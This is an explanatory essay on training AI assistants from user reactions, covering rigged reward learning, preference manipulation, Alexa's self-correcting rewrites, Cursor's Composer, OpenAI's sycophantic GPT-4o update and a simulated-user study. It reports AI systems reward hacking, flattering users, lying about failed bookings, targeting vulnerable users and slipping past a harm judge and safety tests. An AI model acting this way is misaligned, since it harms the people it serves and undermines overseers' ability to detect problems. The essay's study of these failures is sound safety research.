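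An assistant that scores itself on her goal instead of her approval can have the same incentive, because it uses the goal it has inferred. In the kitchen, the assistant expects to earn +1 every evening if it is sure she wants the table cleared, and 0 if it is sure she wants her papers left. It therefore gets more reward by concluding that she wants the table cleared, whether or not she does.

### Clearing the table late at night

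Suppose that late at night, when she is tired, she objects to an unwanted clearing only 10% of the time instead of 40%. Stray objections stay at 5%. The assistant initially gives "cleared" a 60% probability and can predict that a late clearing will draw few objections. But its reaction model doesn't include the time of day, so it revises that probability as usual, to 70.4% after silence and 15.8% after an objection.

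If it clears early in the evening, she objects 19% of the time. If it clears late, she objects 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7% of the time. Its average belief afterwards is:

early: 0.81 × 70.4% + 0.19 × 15.8% = 60%

late: 0.93 × 70.4% + 0.07 × 15.8% ≈ 67%

The choice of hour alone raises the expected belief by seven points. An assistant that takes the hour into account treats silence at a late hour as very weak evidence and raises its belief only to 61%. An objection at that hour lowers its belief to 43%, and its average belief across the two reactions stays at 60%.

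The clearing itself is worth the same at either hour, so an assistant that plans ahead will choose the hour that makes later evenings look better:

| | Average belief afterwards | Value it expects on the next evening | Real average value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears early | 60% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Clears late and ignores the hour | 67% | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Clears late and allows for the hour | 60% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

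The assistant that ignores the hour prefers to clear late, which is worse for her, while the one that accounts for the hour prefers to clear early, because it learns more from her reaction then. A correct reaction model therefore gives the assistant a reason to act when she is most able to object.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and others have developed definitions for this problem. *Reward function learning the learning process* uses a household robot as an example. In one version the robot has levers that set its own reward, and in another it has to ask its owner whether to cook or wash. Using the levers is an obvious way to cheat, but asking can also be a way to cheat. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows this with the example of a child who wants career advice.

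A child will become either a banker or a doctor, and decides which by asking one parent. Success as a banker scores 10 under the banker goal, while success as a doctor scores 1 under the doctor goal. The child therefore expects a higher score if the parent says "banker".

- The learning process is *riggable* if the learner's choice of actions changes, on average, which goal it ends up with. This is the case if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.
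- It is *unriggable* if no choice of actions changes that average. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if the learner is only finding out a fact that its actions can't affect. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals what both think.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. If the parents' answers are independent, they sometimes disagree, and then the child's choice of parent decides the career, though the child can't tell in advance which parent will give which answer. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that such processes generally stop being unriggable once the learner can get extra information. For example, a child who overhears the mother praising bankers can make a banking career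 more likely by asking her.

Unriggable learning can go wrong even without extra information. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program whose colour depends on a coin toss. It is normally rewarded if that colour wins, but before the toss it can arrange to get the opposite reward. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up with a reward for White winning, so the process is unriggable. The program still chooses the opposite reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

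In symbols, let h be the full record of what the learner did and observed, R a candidate reward function, and ρ the learning process, which gives each R a probability P(R | h, ρ). The average reward function it has learned is:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) × R, summed over R

Let π now stand for the learner's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The process is unriggable if, starting from any partial record h₀, this average is the same for every policy:

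Σ P(h | h₀, π) × e(h), summed over h

It is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment μ alone, and the record matters only for what it reveals about μ:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h), summed over μ

The environment here includes the people in it. With two candidate goals, e(h) depends only on the belief in "cleared". The kitchen assistant that ignores the hour is riggable, since clearing early leads to an average belief of 60% in "cleared" and clearing late leads to 67%.

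In practice, learning is hard to influence only to the extent that the reaction model is accurate, even when the assistant treats people's values as already fixed. A commenter on the post *Uninfluenceable agents* asks why anyone would consider a process that doesn't treat them as fixed, since inverse reinforcement learning and CIRL both do. This is a good point about assistance games in theory, but the assistant that ignores the hour also treats her goal as fixed, and it applies Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong reaction model.

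Riggable learning can even lead to choices that are worse under every goal. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whatever the career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learner with an unriggable learning process never accepts such a certain loss when it follows its best policy.

### Career advice in a grid world

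Armstrong and colleagues tested this with simple programs that learned by trial and error in a grid of twelve squares. The money is one step north of the start, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step lowers the reward by 0.1. The ordinary learner gives the two goals equal weight until it asks a parent, then takes its goal from the first one it asks.

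The researchers compared it with a *counterfactual* learner, whose goal is whatever it would have learned by walking straight to the mother, whether or not it goes to her. They counted the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its score under the correct goal | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back for the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
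| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could have predicted. The second case is more worrying, because by asking nobody the learner keeps a 50% weight on banking and so counts taking the money as worth 4.9 points, although either parent would have told it to become a doctor. A kitchen assistant could likewise avoid a question because it can guess that the answer will be "leave them".

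These results show that the failures can happen but overstate how well the remedy works. In a real family, the father might be right, but the researchers defined the correct goal as the one the counterfactual learner uses, so that learner was bound to do at least as well in the long run.

### What she would have said

In theory, the remedy works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an envelope. If a designer tells a program to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the program can't influence its goal. If the designer refers to whatever will be in the envelope in an hour, the program can write its own note. But if the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the program on, writing a note doesn't help, because the note gives no information about what would otherwise have been there.

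To apply this, a designer picks a default policy π and defines the goal as whatever the original process would have learned by following it:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ), summed over h

In the kitchen example, the default could be to clear the table at seven each evening. If the assistant clears it at midnight instead, it has to infer from her reaction how she would have reacted at seven. It can infer very little from silence at midnight, so it gains nothing by waiting until she is tired. This remedy removes the incentive to steer her, but it works only if the assistant has a good model of her reactions at both hours.

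Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

That is a serious drawback for a home assistant. She needs to be able to tell it that bills are different from newspapers, and the assistant can influence whether she does by how it words its questions. It is still better to let her add the goal, because the assistant will certainly keep making mistakes if it can't learn about the bills, and it may never have much reason to steer her. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify.

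### When the assistant changes what she wants

The assistant might also change her goal, if she gets used to the clear table and comes to like it. Her reactions would then be sincere, and an accurate reaction model would infer that her goal had changed. But that inference wouldn't show whether the assistant had helped her or worn her down.

Suppose she wants her papers left at first, but after 20 evenings of clearing she gets used to it and prefers a clear table from then on. Leaving the papers all year scores 0. The score for clearing them every evening depends on whose judgement counts:

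| Whose judgement counts | Score for a year of clearing |
|---|---|
| Hers at the start | −365 |
| Hers on each evening | −20 + 345 = +325 |
| Hers at the end | +365 |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of sequential decisions so that a person's reward function can change, partly because of what the AI does. They then ask which version of the person the AI should serve, and find that every answer has drawbacks.

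Scoring each outcome by what the person wants at the time can reward a system for changing what they want, though it seems fair because the person at that time has to live with the result. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks approximate this objective, since each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. They also prove, for a simplified case with one irreversible change, that the incentive to influence someone always appears if the system can keep the changed person happier on average and plans far enough ahead.

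Judging everything by the user's final preferences takes advantage of hindsight, but it gives the assistant even more freedom to change her, because her earlier objections no longer count at all.

Using a person's original judgement would give the assistant a fixed fact to learn, but it can lock that judgement in. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him more, and will try to persuade him again if he starts to have doubts. Serving people's original wishes can also make them miserable. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so his assistant encourages him to become one, and he turns out to hate it.

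The remaining option is to use what she would want on reflection, if she were well informed and thinking clearly. Carroll and colleagues don't object to this if someone can identify the right preferences, but somebody has to decide which ones those are. *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* argues that people often have no complete goal to report. Someone who says he wants money, and confirms it when asked, probably hasn't considered being rich but despised and unable to buy anything. The post recommends testing his answer with similar hypotheticals. In the kitchen, the assistant could ask whether she would still want a clear table in the week her taxes are due. But the assistant can also steer her towards an answer through its choice of hypothetical.

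Making the assistant plan less far ahead can remove the incentive for some harmful influence, but not all of it. With the numbers above, an assistant that looks no more than 40 evenings ahead gains nothing by wearing her down. But clickbait gets a click today and reduces trust only later, so a short planning horizon encourages it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

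Another approach is to compare her with the person she would have become without the assistant, and to rule out any behaviour that would make her turn out differently. This also rules out tutors and therapy chatbots, whose purpose is to change people. Carroll and colleagues propose allowing only behaviour that every version of her would rate at least as highly as having no assistant. Wiping the table around the papers would probably be allowed, but clearing them away would not, because the person she was at the start objects. In many settings, this rule would prevent the assistant from doing anything.

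The paper compares eight objectives, and each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. Its examples are tiny and invented, and they assume that the system knows exactly how the person's preferences would change. The argument that no objective is free of problems still holds, since better knowledge of those preferences wouldn't help. But the examples can't show how often real assistants change what people want.

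### Approval now and judgement later

There is now some evidence that people's approval in the moment can differ from their later judgement, so it matters which of the two an assistant uses.

The largest study is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement, or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were at least moderately risky.

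The researchers then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, moderately or severely risky conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted or made judgements against their own values. It was still above average when there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

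In the December conversations, some users had sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when they first saw the draft would have been misleading evidence of what they wanted.

The classifier used expressions of regret as one sign of harm, so the low approval in this comparison partly reflects how the conversations were selected. The finding that risky conversations get more approval doesn't have this problem, although it can't show that users would have liked a more careful answer less. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't follow people across conversations, so they didn't observe the same person approving and then changing their mind.

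In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. After each conversation, people with the agreeable chatbot felt better and more understood than those with the neutral one, and rated the conversation as more helpful. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70).

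The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. They found no difference in how much time people spent with others. Participants also didn't say they regretted using the chatbot, so the study shows a downside that ratings after each conversation didn't capture, but it doesn't show that people changed their minds. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

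Approval can also fade without any harm. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who set goals with an AI chatbot were at first about half a standard deviation more satisfied than people who used a written questionnaire, but the difference was no longer significant at a later measurement. An assistant that recorded only first impressions would overestimate how much people valued its help.

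These studies are about chatbots, and nobody has measured the same effect for tidying robots. They still give us good reason not to treat a pleased reaction as proof of success, and they matter even more to companies that train language models on user approval.

### Rules for the kitchen

The designer should fix in advance when the assistant clears the table and when it asks questions. It might clear at seven, when she is usually in the kitchen, and ask on Sunday mornings. If she lives with someone who likes a clear table, the designer also has to decide whose answer counts for whose papers. Otherwise the assistant can ask whichever of them is more likely to approve.

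A fixed schedule only removes the choice of timing that the assistant could exploit. If the scheduled hour were midnight and the reaction model ignored the hour, the average belief would still rise to 67%. So the schedule should use an hour when she is likely to notice and object. The assistant can ask an extra question when it is unsure and the stakes justify the interruption, as long as the timing doesn't depend on which answer it expects. If several times would suit her equally well, it can pick one at random.

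The assistant can also check for steering before it acts, by using the reaction rates it has observed at that hour to calculate what it will believe afterwards, averaged over the possible reactions. If that average differs from its current belief, for example 67% instead of 60%, the reaction model is missing something. The designer can run the same calculation for different people and different wordings of a question.

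The designer should measure success separately from the reactions the assistant uses to revise the inferred goal. A week later, the designer could ask her whether the evenings had gone as she wanted. Every few months, the assistant could stop clearing for a week and start again only if she asks it to. The designer should use the results to judge the assistant but not give them to it as a score to maximise, because the assistant could then again gain by changing what she wants.

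The assistant also shouldn't count a preference it has created as a success unless the user asked for help with changing. She may have bought the assistant because she wanted to become tidier. If she asks in January for help keeping the table clear and tells it in March to leave her papers alone, it can remind her once of the earlier request. Then it should leave the papers, since she can easily have them cleared tomorrow.

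## Training one model on many people's reactions

When a kitchen assistant keeps its own belief about one person, its mistakes affect one household. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants often collect reactions from many users instead, and use them to adjust one shared model's *weights*, the numbers inside a neural network that determine what it does. Everyone then gets the adjusted model, including people who never reacted to anything.

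Suppose a company did this with the 1,000 kitchens from the first evening, where 600 people want the table cleared and 400 want their papers left. After the assistants clear all the tables, 190 people object and 810 say nothing. The company scores each silence after clearing as +1 and each objection as −1. Leaving the papers draws no reaction, so it scores 0. Clearing scores 0.81 − 0.19 = +0.62 on average, so training produces a model that clears every table.

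With separate beliefs, all but about 3% of the assistants belonging to the 400 would have stopped clearing after ten evenings. The shared model doesn't stop, because other people's silences outweigh the objections. (Separate beliefs cause mistakes too, when stray objections lead to lock-in.)

The scoring can also reward clearing tables that nobody wants cleared. If all 1,000 people wanted their papers left, 60% of them would still stay silent on any one evening, so clearing would score 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. A company with an accurate reaction model would infer from the 40% who objected that nobody wanted a clear table, but training on the raw score skips this inference. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on the measured reward through behaviour that the reward wasn't meant to favour.

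A better reaction model would fix the scoring but wouldn't help the 400, because if the shared model can't tell households apart, clearing every table is still right more often than wrong. To serve everyone, the model needs information about each person, which it can also use to identify who is easiest to please.

### Rephrased requests to Alexa

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, was an early case of large-scale learning from people's reactions. When Alexa mishears a request, some people rephrase it. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, used these rephrasings to correct the original requests without hand-labelled data.

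Alexa's designers took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and divided them into sessions, in which each request came within 45 seconds of the last. They counted a session as a failure if the customer cut Alexa off, for instance by saying "stop", or gave up after Alexa couldn't find what they had asked for. They counted every other session as a success, so they treated silence as approval too.

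The system then used the sessions to estimate how often each request led to each other request, to success or to failure. For an original request a and a possible replacement b, it calculated:

score of b = P(success | b) × N(a, b)

N(a, b) is how often, on average, customers who start with a get to b, directly or after other attempts. If the best replacement scored higher than the original's success rate, Alexa used it from then on. Someone who seemed to say "play maj and dragons" would get Imagine Dragons. Alexa didn't ask for confirmation, because the researchers considered the question annoying.

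In an A/B test, where some customers got the new version and others the old one, the rewrites reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30% over two weeks. Three months after the release, rewrites that made things significantly better outnumbered those that made them significantly worse by 11.8 to 1. The failures were identified by another machine-learning model, so these figures measure apparent failures, not customers' stated opinions of the service.

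Some rewrites were wrong. For example, the system learned to replace "play Carter Five by Lil Wayne" with a request for *Carter Four*. The researchers suggest that such mistakes can come from a period when the original request often failed and people settled for something similar. The system then treated their second choice as what they had originally meant.

### When a fix hides the error

Once the rewrites were in use, they changed the data that the next version learned from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes how this could undo the system's own corrections. Suppose the system has learned to change the misheard request "play theme" to "play Team by Lorde". Customers now get their song, so the logs record "play theme" as successful. The next version learns from those logs that the request needs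 no rewrite, and drops the correction. The errors return, customers start rephrasing again, and the system relearns the same correction.

Treating every rewrite as though the customer had said it causes the opposite problem. If the system wrongly changes "play la da dee", which worked, to "play lady", customers have to repeat themselves. The system then treats the repetition as evidence that "play la da dee" was a faulty request. Both errors resemble the kitchen assistant's failure to separate what it did from what the person did.

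To solve this, the researchers compared how the same request fared with and without the rewrite, and calculated the probability that the rewrite did better. The system relies on a rewrite more when this probability is high, and less when customers follow it with a similar request, which suggests the rewrite missed what they wanted. After almost six weeks of tests in six languages, customers had 23% to 31% fewer failed requests than with the earlier system. The earlier system got worse at choosing rewrites as it retrained on new feedback, whereas the new one improved.

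The system still had two weaknesses. First, for rare or personal requests, it had too little evidence and followed whichever group of customers was larger. The researchers say that other, personalised parts of Alexa could handle many of these requests. Second, if a popular rewrite suddenly started failing, the system might need to see about as many failures as it had seen successes before dropping it. The kitchen assistant had the same problem when tax season began, but here many customers would be waiting for the correction.

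### A new coding model every five hours

Alexa's system learned a list of replacements, and an engineer could read or delete any of them. Cursor, the company behind the coding assistant Composer, instead uses reactions to adjust the model's weights. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is worth doing because the programmer is the hardest part of the working environment to simulate. Training on real users avoids the errors that simulated users would introduce.

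In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from people's work with the current version. It converts their responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and tests the result for serious regressions before release. The cycle takes about five hours, so people are reacting to nearly the same model that the company is training. With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

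In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the company reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The assistant's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. Part of the reward depends on the model's edits, so the first measure may not be independent of the reward. The improvements are plausible but small, and nobody outside the company has checked them.

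Jackson and colleagues report two failures in training Composer. One involved the tool calls that Composer makes to read files or run commands. The company originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a good result scores +1 and a bad one −1. A task with a 30% chance of success scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while an invalid call effectively scores 0 because the example is removed from the training data. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. They don't explain how they discovered the problem.

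The other failure was harder to recognise. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking about an ambiguous request is good behaviour, so a single conversation might have looked fine. The engineers noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward to stop the decline. They say editing rates would otherwise have fallen sharply. In the kitchen, each question counts against the assistant because it interrupts someone, but apparently nothing in Cursor's reward would eventually have made another question a bad choice.

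Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in front of real users, who are trying to get work done and will complain. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but both failures happened because the reward didn't capture what users wanted, and engineers had to repair it themselves each time.

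### The update that OpenAI withdrew

If code stays in a project, that is some evidence that it worked. But when someone asks a chatbot for personal advice, the chatbot's maker often has only the person's immediate reaction to judge the advice by.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

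OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

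So thumbs data probably contributed, but it isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results that isolate the effect of the ratings. It also thought the ratings were generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the users' reactions were positive.

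That decision shows that an A/B test can add little when it measures the same kind of reaction that the training rewards. OpenAI's tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had become better at pleasing people would do well on these even if it had not become more helpful. The testers' unease was the only warning sign that OpenAI reported having before the release, and the company overruled it.

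About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so a mistake in one set of weights could reach many of them within days. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results were good, and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also reward a system for changing what people want.

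### Simulated users who reward harm

Several months before that episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on approval can do to a chatbot. The study used simulated users because running the experiment on real people would be expensive and could hurt them.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and put it in four settings. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 different conversation openings.

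| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | Wants to book something, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Claim that the booking succeeded, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, which made the user more likely to do it |
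| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The training repeated the same steps in every round:

1. The current chatbot talked to the simulated users.
2. A language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
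4. A training method called KTO made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

Before training, the chatbot's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, apart from some of its advice on actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same happened with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. A safety-trained model can evidently become harmful without producing anything terrible at the start, since KTO can build on small differences between nearly harmless replies.

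In these first runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. This is realistic for a failed booking, because users can't object to an error they can't see, but much less so for therapy, where many people would value an honest answer. The researchers therefore mixed two kinds of therapy users. Some had background notes describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and gave high ratings to encouragement. The others had notes describing them as independent, and preferred sound advice.

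Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate answers. When the researchers changed only the character traits in the notes about one user, the advice changed too.

Targeting gets the highest total reward because each group gives high ratings to the treatment it gets. In the kitchen example, the company's model couldn't identify the 400 people, so it treated them according to the majority's reactions. The therapy chatbot, by contrast, could identify its minority and gave them what they approved of, even though it was bad for them.

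The chatbot could learn to target vulnerable users without being told they were gullible. In one variation, the vulnerable users' notes mentioned a liking for red and the other users' notes a liking for blue, and the chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. In another, both groups had identical openings, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of its conversations with the others. Half the users in these variations were vulnerable.

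### Safety training and a judge

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round of training, one of two remedies they tried. In some runs, these examples made up 75% of the data. The remedy did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

They also had GPT‑4o-mini judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training, even if users had rated them highly. They tested a simple instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

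In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to flag this, even though the researchers had told it to count hiding an error from the user as deception. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the obvious harm, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

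The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on standard safety tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of the users had been vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety examples to the therapy training improved the test scores without removing the harm, which could make a company more confident in a model that is no safer.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped either. When the researchers had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasons before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer.

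The simulation has limits. The booking tool always fails, and the users who try something harmful always enjoy it. The researchers also designed the vulnerable users to reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. It does show that a model can learn to find such people through training if they exist, and the argument requires only a small minority. The ratings of Claude conversations described earlier make the existence of that minority more plausible, since risky conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

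### Evidence since 2024

The closest later test with real users is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which compared three versions of a chatbot in a live product, each on at least a million prompts. The chatbot received more "Love" reactions the more heavily its training rewarded replies likely to get them. The version with the strongest such reward also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a friendly goodbye. This was a much milder form of reward hacking than the one in the simulation.

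El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, report that misalignment can emerge when language models compete for audiences. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines deliberate abuse by ordinary users who can only rate a model's answers. They can use those ratings to insert information into the model that everyone uses, so one person's dishonest ratings can lead it to give other people wrong answers.

Researchers have also developed better ways to measure manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. It measured how often models used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. The experiments didn't study training on feedback, but a company could run similar ones before and after such training. The finding that a chatbot learns to single out vulnerable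 users still comes only from experiments with simulated people.

### Learning from complaints

If approval is so easy to exploit, a company could try to learn mainly from dissatisfaction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this in *DRIFT*, an acronym unrelated to the drift of an inferred goal. They point out that only 1–3% of users give explicit ratings, often those who feel strongly, whereas many more show dissatisfaction by correcting the chatbot or asking it to try again.

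Their data came from nearly 89,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. About 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction, according to labels from GPT‑4, which had derived its criteria from conversations with thumbs ratings. In 491 conversations, a dissatisfied user became satisfied after the chatbot revised its answer. The method has four steps:

1. Train the model to prefer the later answer in those 491 cases.
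2. For every other complaint, record the answer that prompted it as the "rejected" answer.
3. Have the current model write a new answer, with the complaint in view and an instruction to improve. This is the "chosen" answer.
4. Train the model to prefer the chosen answer, then return to step 3 with the updated model.

The training uses *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity for each pair:

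loss = −ln σ(k × (rise for the chosen answer − rise for the rejected answer))

Each "rise" is the increase in the answer's log-probability compared with a frozen reference model. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and k sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If the two answers are nearly identical, any change that makes one more likely does the same for the other, so the model learns almost nothing. This can happen when a model generates both answers. Using an answer that a person disliked helps keep the two answers different.

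Wang and colleagues trained two versions of the Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. They tested them on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and AlpacaEval 2, where a language model chooses between two answers. The table covers the first two rounds of training and gives, for each model, the version with the higher WildBench score:

| Model | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2 wins | Wins after correcting for length |
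|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| 7B, after the 491 pairs | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| 7B, after DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |
| 14B, before training | 55.1 | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| 14B, after the 491 pairs | 54.9 | 40.3% | 45.8% |
| 14B, after DRIFT | 58.4 | 48.8% | 45.4% |

The WildBench gains of about three points came almost entirely from the complaints. The AlpacaEval gains of 9 and 12 points look more impressive but shrink to 3 and 2 after the correction for length, and the 491 pairs alone did about as well. Longer answers therefore probably explain much of the headline improvement. (Another 14B version did reach 47.5% after the correction.)

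DRIFT was also more stable than competing methods. SPIN, which trains a model to prefer answers that satisfied users over its own answers, reduced the 7B model's WildBench score to 37.9 after two rounds. In a longer run with DRIFT, the same model's score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and was 51.2 in the fifth.

DRIFT worked nearly as well when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaints, so most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding the kind of answer people disliked, and little from what they said about it. This fits the mixed results Liu and colleagues got when they trained on the content of complaints. It also means that the method leaves much of the personal information in a complaint unused.

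DRIFT's one real protection against manipulation is that its complaints come from old conversations with a different chatbot. The model in training therefore can't influence the reactions it learns from, whereas it could in a riggable learning process. A company that repeated the method with fresh complaints about its own model would lose this protection.

Training on complaints can also penalize honesty. In the booking example, a user may well complain if told that the booking failed, but won't if falsely told that it succeeded. DRIFT would then record the honest message as the rejected answer. No user sees the new answer, so the method doesn't confirm that it is better. Wang and colleagues found no increase in toxicity or in successful attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, but the manipulative chatbots in the simulation also did well on a toxicity test.

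### When shared training is worth the risk

The best argument for training on real reactions is that people run into problems that designers and simulated users don't. No engineer would have thought of every way that Alexa could mishear a song title. This argument is strongest when a later event shows whether the help worked, such as a song that keeps playing or code that stays in a project. Even with such evidence, Cursor's engineers had to watch for behaviour that improved the score without helping anyone.

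It is much weaker for personal advice, where a pleased user may be worse off and may not find out for months. A company learning from these conversations would do better to use the reactions to find problems, have people review a sample, and train on their conclusions. This is slower and costs more than using thumbs ratings directly, and the problem remains because reviewers also make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. But a reviewer who isn't part of the conversation usually reveals nothing personal that the model could target.

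Bad changes are also harder to undo in a trained model. Amazon could delete one bad rewrite and leave the rest alone, but OpenAI had to restore an entire earlier model because nobody can find and remove just the few weights that make a chatbot flatter people. A company that trains on reactions should therefore keep earlier versions ready to restore, and should release new ones to a small group first.

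None of this helps a minority when the majority's reactions outweigh its own. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that learn what each person wants, but acknowledges that this knowledge makes manipulation easier. A model that knows someone's values and weaknesses can choose the argument they are least able to resist, and over time it could shift their preferences towards whatever is profitable.

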